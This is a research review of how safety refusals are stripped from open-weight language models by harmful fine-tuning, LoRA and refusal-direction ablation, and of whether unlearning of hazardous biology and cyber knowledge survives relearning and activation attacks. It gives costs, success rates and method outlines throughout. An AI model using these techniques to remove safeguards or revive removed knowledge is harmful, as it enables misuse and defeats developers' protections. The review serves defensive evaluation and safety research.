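In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They tested it on 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share with the worst possible rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The researchers also found that harmless-looking training data can weaken refusals.

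In the same month, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that a much larger model gave no more protection. Llama 2-Chat 70B was the most capable open-weight model at its release, and Meta had invested heavily in its safety training. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They spent less than $200, including the cost of generating the training data, and needed only one graphics processor.

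In Lermen and colleagues' main test, the original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refused five. The fine-tuned model scored 63% on a general knowledge test, compared with 62% before fine-tuning. It also lost most of its refusals on copyright, a category left out of the training data, so by 2023 fine-tuning could already remove refusals beyond the categories it trained on. The researchers did not release the fine-tuned model.

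Removing safety training kept getting cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports stripping it from Meta's Llama 3 models in minutes of computing time, for cents, without reducing their performance. *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), by Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, is subtitled "Unaligning LLMs With a Single Unlabeled Prompt", which suggests that an attacker may now need very little data.

Fine-tuning may remove refusals so easily partly because it leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests in place. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. A linear classifier fitted to each original model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the fine-tuned version with at least 97.7% accuracy. This was true even of a model that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

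At the end of the request, the two groups of activations were about as far apart as before. But just before the reply began, the distance had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals. The training had apparently disturbed the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. If harmful fine-tuning works in the same way, it only has to break this link, which safety training created, and the model still knows how to recognise harmful requests and how to refuse.

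By 2025, OpenAI had added checks to its fine-tuning service. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini became slightly safer after fine-tuning through this service on two harmless datasets, whereas open models given the same kind of training became less safe. OpenAI's log recorded a safety evaluation of the fine-tuned model.

When OpenAI was deciding whether to release gpt-oss as an open model, it assumed that attackers would be able to remove the model's refusals. Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous the model could become if modified by an adversary with technical expertise and more than a million dollars' worth of computing time. Overall, their most dangerous versions scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its threshold for high risk in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, these versions were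 at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The argument rested mainly on what the model could do without its refusals.

The broadest test so far confirms that assumption. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning, to 21 open-weight models. It scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing replies. For each combination of model and attack, it searched for the most harmful version whose score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 10%.

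Every model, including five that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, had at least one version that scored above 0.74. Scores after ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 or 0.82, depending on how many weights it changed. In a smaller trial, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, so size again offered no protection.

### What unlearning adds for an attacker

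Someone who has the weights gains very little from using unlearning to remove refusals. Fine-tuning removes nearly all refusals from models much larger than any open-weight model in the unlearning experiments. In the one direct comparison, fine-tuning did about as well as unlearning on the narrow topic and better on the broad one.

The main advantage that Mushtaq and colleagues claim for unlearning is that it needs only requests and the model's own refusals, with no harmful example answers. A company customising a model may well prefer not to collect or train on harmful answers. The advantage is small for an attacker, since ten examples were enough to remove refusals in 2023 and other models can write them. Other methods also need no such answers. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals by rewarding compliance, and Russinovich and colleagues used an unlabelled prompt.

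Unlearning may also do less damage to a model's abilities, as the Qwen result suggests, but a competent attacker can probably avoid the damage with either method. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model without measurable loss, and OpenAI kept gpt-oss's performance intact with only mild adjustment.

Unlearning refusals can only expose what a model already knows, while fine-tuning can remove refusals and also teach the model new skills. OpenAI's researchers used fine-tuning for both purposes when they wanted the most dangerous version of gpt-oss.

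The strongest case for unlearning as a distinct threat comes from OpenAI's service. OpenAI rejected the openly harmful training sets that Song and colleagues submitted for comparison but allowed the unlearning runs, which had a modest effect. Unlearning's advantage depends on what a provider checks for, and the detector suggests that providers can also check for refusals. The advantage does not apply to open-weight models, where nobody checks the data.

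Methods for removing knowledge can also remove refusals, but on this evidence they have given attackers little that they didn't already have. The refusals of open-weight models would be about as easy to train away if researchers had never published an unlearning method.

### Small models and automatic scores

There is little direct evidence for that judgement. The open models in the unlearning experiments had between 3 and about 7 billion parameters and were modest even by 2025 standards. GPT-4o is more capable, but the safeguards around it make its result hard to interpret. Fine-tuning worked at least as well on large models as on small ones, and unlearning probably would too, though neither group tested this. Unlearning might even work better on larger models, if they are less likely to produce broken text when they lose their usual reply.

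The scores are also less reliable than they look, because Llama Guard can mark a reply unsafe even when it has no meaningful content. After gradient ascent, Song and colleagues found broken replies, including one that was little more than the word "as" repeated. Llama Guard marked it unsafe because the request had been harmful. The researchers left such cases out when comparing methods, but the 61.8-fold average for Phi includes them. The broken replies did not inflate that average, since removing gradient ascent would raise it to about 71.

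Mushtaq and colleagues instead measured how often the models refused. They counted a vague or mistaken answer as a lost refusal, just like a detailed and accurate one. Their results therefore show that unlearning and fine-tuning suppress refusals to a similar degree, but not which method gives an attacker the more useful model.

Hossain and colleagues had the same difficulty with fine-tuning. When they searched for the highest harmfulness score and ignored any loss of general ability, one Qwen model's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. That model scored as very harmful but could hardly have helped anyone. Their main harmfulness score also agreed only moderately with three other automatic measures of harmfulness (correlations of 0.54 to 0.71).

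Human readers can catch some of these errors. In one test, Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 replies from their altered model, which confirmed that it had almost stopped refusing. Judging whether the replies would help someone cause serious harm requires specialists and tests like the ones OpenAI ran on biology. Neither unlearning study included such a test, and models of this size may not have much dangerous expertise to reveal even when they stop refusing.

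## Experiments that delete the refusal direction

Unlearning and harmful fine-tuning both remove refusals by training the model further. Refusal ablation removes them without further training, by applying the projection from the French and English example to the difference between harmful and harmless requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) showed that this edit works on a wide range of chat models.

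### One direction in thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests at several places in the network. They then used the difference that worked best on a separate set of instructions as the refusal direction.

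They then ran two tests on new instructions. In the first, they deleted the direction while each model responded to 100 harmful instructions. The unedited models had refused nearly all of them, but the edited models refused far fewer and often wrote replies that an automatic classifier marked unsafe. In the second, the researchers added the direction while each model responded to 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse requests they normally answer. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

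Neither test would be convincing alone. Harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways, so a difference between their average activations might reflect only their subject matter. The first test, in which deleting the direction stops refusals, is better evidence, but damage to the model could produce the same result, since a model that writes gibberish doesn't refuse either. Damage is a poor explanation for the second test, in which the direction is added, because a broken model would not start fluently refusing questions about yoga. The main doubt about the second test is that adding a large signal might trigger refusals by some route the model never normally uses, but then deleting the direction would not stop ordinary refusals. Together, the tests support the claim that these models need the direction to refuse and that adding it is enough to make them refuse.

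The tests do not rule out other directions with the same effects, or show what this direction represents inside the model. It could represent recognition that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Gemma's response about the dangers of yoga suggests that the direction at least partly represents recognition of harm.

A programmer can apply the projection each time the model runs or build it into the weights once, with the same result. Arditi and colleagues estimated that the computing costs less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Unlike the fine-tuning by Lermen and colleagues, ablation needs no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method made refusals only marginally easier to remove, because people could already remove them by fine-tuning.

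The edited models still followed instructions, including instructions to behave safely. Llama 2 comes with a system prompt, a standing text placed before every conversation, that tells it to avoid harmful content. The edited 70-billion-parameter version complied with 4.4% of 159 harmful requests with this prompt and 62.9% without it. The largest Qwen model has a much shorter system prompt that gives no such guidance, and it complied with 78% or 79% either way. Llama 2's prompt offers little protection in practice, since anyone running their own copy can leave it out.

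### How many directions control refusal

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said that their way of finding the direction was probably not the best one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used training instead of averaging activations to search for directions with three properties: deleting the direction stops refusals, adding it causes them, and deleting it leaves replies to harmless requests unchanged.

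They found whole regions of such directions, which they call *concept cones*, in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. A cone starts from a few arrows at right angles to one another and includes every mixture of them in positive amounts. With two arrows, the cone is the quarter of a flat plane between them. The researchers found cones with up to five arrows, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of arrows grew. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more arrows than smaller models did.

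These directions might all act on the same mechanism even if they are at right angles, because later layers can mix signals that were separate earlier. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and found several. The directions tended to be less effective when the researchers searched for more of them, but in one small Gemma model, each additional deletion removed more refusals.

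That is reasonable evidence for more than one mechanism, but it has a weakness, which the researchers partly acknowledge. They trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced by editing the models along the original averaged direction. The search may therefore have been biased towards directions that imitate the original one.

A model may decline a request because it is harmful, but also because it leaves out necessary information, asks for something the model cannot do, or assumes that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions differed considerably. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, typical pairs in Gemma 2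 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. In Gemma, each one made the model refuse at least 92% of the test requests, whether harmful or harmless. The refusals differed mainly in wording. Depending on the direction, the model said that it was confused, that it was not human, that the request was immoral or that the answer could be dangerous.

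Deleting the directions produced much less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of refused requests that each model stopped refusing.

| Model | Directions from a single category (lowest to highest) | Direction from all categories pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 14 | 81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 to 39 | 70 |
| Qwen 7B | 1 to 74 | 87 |

The pooled direction is still a single direction, so the result is consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that one deletion can remove most refusals. Joad and colleagues explain the pattern by breaking the activations down into more specific features. They found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, and others specific to a particular subject or style. On this account, each direction is a different mixture of features that includes the shared core.

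Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, and several different directions worked about equally well. But even five directions together did not reliably capture refusals in general.

The single-direction account fits less well for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes attempts to remove refusal from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's open-weight models. Deleting the usual kind of direction reversed only 4% of refusals. Deleting a direction calculated from the model's reasoning stopped 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) suggests a reason. In the reasoning models it covers, the written reasoning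 carries part of the refusal, so editing the activations does not fully remove the refusal.

Fine-tuning still removes refusals from gpt-oss, as OpenAI's tests showed. For ordinary chat models, treating refusal as a single direction is a good approximation for removing safety refusals, but it poorly describes how models decline requests in general. Researchers who design defences around one direction therefore have to check whether an attacker could use another.

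### Effects on other abilities and behaviour

Arditi and colleagues found that deleting the refusal direction did little damage to general ability. In the largest model from each of the five families, scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 percentage points on a general knowledge test, and by between −0.7 and +1.5 points on school mathematics.

The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where all five models lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. Imprecise edits probably also contribute. In seven models that Wollschläger and colleagues tested, deleting the averaged direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for a direction trained to leave harmless replies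 unchanged.

Other versions of the edit can do much more damage. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared four publicly available tools on models with roughly 7 to 15 billion parameters. Depending on the tool and the model, the change in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 points, which is within the margin of error, to a loss of 18.8 points, which is outside it and amounts to more than a quarter of that model's original score. Mathematics may be especially sensitive because a small error in one step can spoil all the later ones. Two of the tools changed the average mathematics score by less than 0.3 points, so removing refusals does not have to cause large losses. Young measured mathematics scores in only a few of the 16 models, which is too few to say how common large losses are.

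Ability tests can also miss changes in how a model makes decisions. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, cites a July 2026 experiment that looked for such changes by comparing original and edited versions of two models, from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, on 21,600 predictions of whether shares on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over a week. Because the task drew no refusals, any difference between the versions was an off-target effect.

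The edited models were more optimistic than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They also wrote longer justifications for their predictions and used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticise themselves. Stated confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Neither the original nor the edited models showed any skill at predicting prices.

The result on optimism is the strongest of these because it was the experiment's pre-specified outcome. However, the same person made both edited models, so the changes may partly reflect that person's procedure. It is also unclear whether the optimism would carry over to medical or legal questions. Even so, someone who uses an edited model to make decisions can't assume it will behave like the original on subjects the original would never refuse to discuss.

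As with unlearning, some off-target effects are welcome. In Young's 2026 experiments, 41 of 42 edited models refused significantly fewer harmless requests than the originals did.

### Whether newer models resist the edit

The developer of a newer removal method had reported that deleting directions works increasingly badly on recent models, and Young mainly set out to test that claim in a 2026 study. If the claim is true, model developers might be making refusals harder to remove, whether or not they intend to.

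Young compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models. He applied three or four variants of direction-based removal to every model, with the same limits on the search for a good edit and on how much the edit could change the model. WildGuard, an automatic classifier, then judged the replies to 972 harmful requests. The table shows how much more often the newer model refused than the older one, in percentage points.

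| Older and newer model | Before removal | After direction-based removal (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 |
| Mistral Small (2024) and Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 |

Resistance rose unevenly across model families. In both Qwen pairs, the newer model refused more requests than the older one before removal, and the gap was about as large afterward. The newer Mistral model also refused more before removal, but no longer did afterward. Gemma's small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code that Young had compiled. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model kept fewer refusals than the older one.

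Only the OLMo pair clearly supports the developer's claim. The two unedited models refused about equally often, but after removal the newer one kept far more of its refusals. Chance could account for many of the smaller differences. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair with a different random starting point, the share of remaining refusals typically changed by about 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25.

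Even the newer OLMo model resisted only the particular edits that Young tried. The most effective of these, which did not rely on refusal directions, left it refusing 10.8% of the harmful requests. A publicly available version that someone else had edited refused 0.7%, with little loss of general ability, so refusals that survive a limited attempt at removal may still be lost to a more determined one.

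The cause of OLMo's resistance is unknown. Its developers may have trained it on more varied refusals, which might spread refusal across more directions. Young cites some evidence for this from a much smaller OLMo model. Paired models also differ in architecture, and some architectures weaken the edit regardless of safety training. The method that does not rely on directions gave no clearer trend across the five pairs. With that method, newer models kept between 26 points less and 34 points more refusal than their predecessors.

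### What a fall in refusals does not show

Many experiments count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is quick but sometimes inaccurate. The search can count a full answer to a harmful request as a refusal because it ends with a warning, or count a reply as an answer when it declines in unusual words or is nonsense. Arditi and colleagues reported a separate safety score for this reason.

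Keyword counts become less reliable once someone has edited the model. Young measured how well they agreed with WildGuard's judgements of the same replies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.73 for unedited models and 0.39 for edited ones. When the keyword search covered only the start of each reply, the two methods gave nearly the same refusal rate on average, but they still differed by about 7 percentage points for a typical edited model. Differences of a few points between edited models therefore mean little if they are based on keyword counts. Nobody checked the replies by hand, so it isn't clear which method was more accurate.

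As in the fine-tuning experiments, a reply that doesn't refuse may be harmless or useless. In the four larger pairs, a second classifier marked only about three quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

*Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) measured usefulness directly in security work, where removing refusals could have a legitimate purpose because models sometimes mistake professionals' authorised requests for attacks. The researchers gave three small Qwen2.5 models 30 defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and scored the answers from 0 to 1. They also included ten requests outside any authorised work to see whether the models would begin to help with misuse.

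| Version of the models | Score on security tasks | Share of security tasks refused | Share of out-of-scope requests with unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Random direction deleted | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction deleted | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Trained on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Deleting the refusal direction barely improved the models' performance on security tasks but increased unsafe compliance more than fourfold. The original models had refused only 17% of the security tasks, so lack of skill probably limited them more than refusals did. Deleting a random direction reduced refusals on these tasks just as much. In an earlier trial on fewer tasks, deleting the refusal direction lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models.

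Training on similar tasks was far more useful to a legitimate user and added little unsafe compliance, although the models may have benefited from practising the test's format. The sample was also small. Three models each answered ten out-of-scope requests, so the increase from 0.10 to 0.47 represents about 11 of 30 replies. The automatic scoring counted a reply as unsafe if it did not refuse and used the language of step-by-step instructions, even if the steps were wrong.

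David and Gervais argue that a fall in refusals alone does not show that the edit released a useful ability. Researchers would also have to show that task scores rose and that general ability held steady. The same standard applies to estimates of danger. Young cites a study in which edited programming models agreed to insert security flaws into code, but model size limited how often they succeeded.

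## Experiments on whether removed knowledge stays removed

Stripping a model's refusals exposes only what the model already knows, so how well unlearning protects depends on whether it erases the knowledge or only makes it harder to reach.

### What a low score means

Most of the evidence comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024. It includes 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but the answers are harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

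The WMDP paper also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method mentioned earlier that makes a model's activations resemble noise. The developer picks a random vector u. On hazardous text, training minimises the squared distance between each activation h and c·u, where c is a fixed number that sets the target's size. On harmless text, training penalises any change from the original activations.

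RMU looks very successful on the benchmark. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. RMU lowered the biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, but lowered the score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

A score near 25% on four-option questions can mean that the model no longer has the knowledge, or that it can't use the knowledge when asked in the usual way. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, examined RMU and another unlearning method and found that rephrasing a question, or placing five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. A rise that large has to start from below 10%, which is worse than guessing. In those cases the model had probably stopped giving valid answers, so the low score is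 weak evidence about what it knew.

A model can also score well without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. For their own tests, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

### Ten harmless examples, or one kind of projection

Łucki and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They consider unlearning to have failed if anyone can recover much of the lost accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that contains little of the removed knowledge.

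They applied this standard to three copies of Zephyr. One had undergone RMU, another negative preference optimization, and the third ordinary safety training, which taught it to refuse questions on the same hazardous subjects. Because a model might refuse to answer, the researchers counted the answer letter, out of four, to which it assigned the highest probability. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions.

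| Attack | RMU | Negative preference optimization | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding a specially optimised opening to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

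*Relearning* is the recovery of unlearned knowledge through a small amount of further training. The retain set covers neighbouring subjects such as general biology, so Łucki and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the ten examples from it as unrelated to the missing knowledge. But a model can't learn the answers to hundreds of questions from ten harmless texts about something else, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

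The result from removing directions is the more important one, because the method is essentially refusal ablation with different averages. Łucki and colleagues compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on the same hazardous questions and removed the difference at each layer. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, as high as the original, and kept its general knowledge.

RMU's design probably makes it especially vulnerable to this attack. It pushes the activations on every hazardous text towards the same vector, which puts much of the protection along one direction. Even deleting a single direction throughout the model raised the score to 54.2%.

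Adding RMU to ordinary safety training therefore doesn't create an independent second barrier, since an attacker who can delete a refusal direction can delete the direction RMU introduces in much the same way. The simplest version of the attack requires the original model, which the developer would not have released, but Łucki and colleagues also devised a version that doesn't need it, and fine-tuning can produce a substitute for the original.

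Negative preference optimization resisted every attack in the table better than RMU did. It also damaged general knowledge more, lowering the score from 58.1% to 52.1% before any attack.

These scores measure whether the model recognizes correct answers, but an attacker needs more than that. After the prompt-based attack, the RMU model could hold a conversation again, but its written answers to WMDP questions were often wrong and overconfident.

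### Retraining on some facts to recover others

When an attacker fine-tunes a model on hazardous material, the model might be recovering old knowledge or learning it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases.

The researchers started with facts that cannot be inferred from one another. Knowing the year of the first moon landing, for instance, does not help anyone work out the year the World Health Organization was founded. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model could recall those remaining facts, the retraining could not have taught them, so the model must have retained them through the unlearning.

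Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They tested the methods on dates of twentieth-century events, general knowledge questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They considered only edits that lowered the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

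The recovery rate for each method is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It was at least 88% in every case. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because correct guesses count towards both scores. If the original model scored 65%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 57%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the unlearned model would be about 32 points above guessing and the original model 40, which means about four fifths of the knowledge survived.

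Deeb and Roger got the opposite result from the same test when they taught a model randomly generated birthdays through fine-tuning and then had it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. Facts a model learns late, from a little fine-tuning, seem much easier to remove than facts from the main training run. Unlearning studies that use invented facts may therefore make a method look more reliable than it would be on real hazardous knowledge.

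A low recovery rate does not prove deletion, because a model might hide each fact in a different way, so that retraining on some facts would not uncover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to build such a case by training a model to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%, so the test detected the hidden knowledge in this case. The test also works only for separate facts. An ability such as programming is hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about one another, and planning work with a pathogen is probably more like programming than like a list of dates.

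### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether the weakness was limited to a few methods. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved versions at several stages of training. Including one publicly released model, they tested 65 models against 11 attacks. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the activations or weights.

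The table shows four of the methods. Conversation is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of longer written answers.

| Model | Biology score (%) | After the strongest change to activations or weights (%) | General knowledge (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 71 | 59 | 0.76 |
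| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning attacks used no more than 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. Some of the attacks trained on biology papers close to the removed subject, so they may have taught the models a little, but one training step cannot have taught them much.

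Tamper attack resistance, a method built to withstand fine-tuning, was the only one that kept the removed knowledge from returning. It also left the model barely able to write fluent text, so its resistance has little practical value. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of six unlearning methods, similarly describes existing methods as either leaving the knowledge recoverable or being too destructive.

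Che and colleagues also attacked nine publicly available versions of Llama 3 8B. Other developers had trained eight of them to refuse harmful requests robustly. Changes to the activations or weights defeated the refusal training in all eight too.

### Newer methods that aim for lasting removal

Two explanations of this fragility appeared in 2026, and each led to a new method. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that unlearning leaves the weights that produce the unwanted answer largely unchanged and turns previously inactive weights into suppressors. Further training easily disturbs the suppressors, and the answer returns. Their method blocks changes to weights that did not help produce the unwanted answer, so unlearning has to change the ones that did.

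Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at activations instead. A model's activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and that relearning quickly reverses those changes. In a simplified mathematical model, they derived how much of the change along one direction an attacker reverses:

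recovered share ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a positive constant. If an attacker reverses 90% of the change along a shared direction in 10 steps, the same 10 steps reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% there takes 1,000 steps. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the high-variance directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, which concentrates the edit along directions where relearning is slow.

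They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure, retraining for up to 100 passes through the accessible facts. The table gives the biology results in percent. The starting method, MLP Breaking, trains certain layers to produce outputs at right angles to their original ones. Gradient filtering, which Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025, removes shared directions from each weight update.

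| Method | Biology score | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP Breaking with gradient filtering | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' change | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

This is by far the best result yet for unlearning after the main training run. Accuracy on held-out knowledge stayed near chance, and general knowledge barely declined. With the final combination, the cybersecurity score rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model.

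The test was small, however. The biology set had 144 questions, so the held-out fifth contained about 29, and the final improvement from 29.7% to 26.4% equals about one question. Most of the gain came from the 2025 filtering method. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to remove partly by how well the model withstood the attack. With only two removed, the biology score returned to 36.7%.

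They also tried an attack tailored to their method, which trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Their method again did better than gradient filtering alone. They did not test adversarial prompts or reducing the model's numerical precision to run it on cheaper hardware, which can also revive unlearned knowledge. They also did not test the long training on new hazardous text that a determined attacker might attempt.

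Other recent methods have passed narrower tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports training Zephyr to resist relearning biology knowledge. After relearning from 60 examples, a model trained with plain negative preference optimization answered 63% of the questions correctly, nearly as many as the original Zephyr in Łucki and colleagues' tests. The protected model answered 36% correctly. But relearning from 60 examples is a weak attack, and even that left the protected model noticeably above chance.

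Li and colleagues retrained their models on a random fifth of the forget set. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the biology score rose from 30.9% to 31.5% with their method and from 31.4% to 32.3% with the 2025 filtering method. The two differ negligibly, but both did better than gradient ascent, where the score rose from 36.7% to 42.3%.

These experiments weaken the claim that nobody can remove knowledge from a trained model. They don't yet refute it, because earlier defences also looked strong until other researchers attacked them. Deeb and Roger, for example, tested a method designed to slow down harmful fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

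### Damage to nearby knowledge

Xiao and colleagues' table shows a small loss of general knowledge, but the overall MMLU score is a lenient measure. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and O'Brien and colleagues count only four of them as biology, so a model could lose much of its knowledge of virology with little effect on the overall score.

Some robust methods fail even this lenient test. *SAUL* (2026) compares several methods on Zephyr, each adjusted so that the model scores about 26% on WMDP. One method designed to resist relearning left the model with a general knowledge score of 41.4%, while another left it with 53.5%. The unedited model scored 58.1% in Łucki and colleagues' experiment. Two models that look equally safe on WMDP can therefore differ greatly in how much general knowledge they have lost.

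The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* aims to protect the harmless knowledge closest to the hazardous knowledge it removes. It records a model's activations on harmless questions that resemble the hazardous ones, such as questions about checking a security patch. It then finds the directions that account for most of the variation in those activations and allows only edits that have no effect along them. In the layers it edits, those directions took up about 8% of the dimensions on average, leaving the rest for unlearning.

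The protection worked, since the edited models kept at least 99.6% accuracy on the matching harmless questions. But they also kept much of the knowledge the edits were meant to remove. One version of the method lowered a Gemma model's cybersecurity score only from 41.1% to 39.1%, and a Granite model's from 38.4% to 31.5%. Another version cut a Qwen model's compliance with hazardous requests from 22.5% to 3.9%, but this drop may reflect new refusals as much as lost knowledge. The edits resisted 100 steps of relearning, though this is less impressive where the model had little to relearn.

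This trade-off may be impossible to avoid entirely where the same facts serve both vaccine research and weapons. *PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes the more modest step of estimating, before unlearning begins, what other knowledge a particular forget set is likely to damage. A developer could then choose a different forget set or decide that the loss is acceptable.

### Leaving the material out of training

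If hazardous text is kept out of the main training run, the knowledge doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text, while most of the removal methods in Che and colleagues' study failed within 16 steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid representation rerouting, the method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability in Che and colleagues' study.

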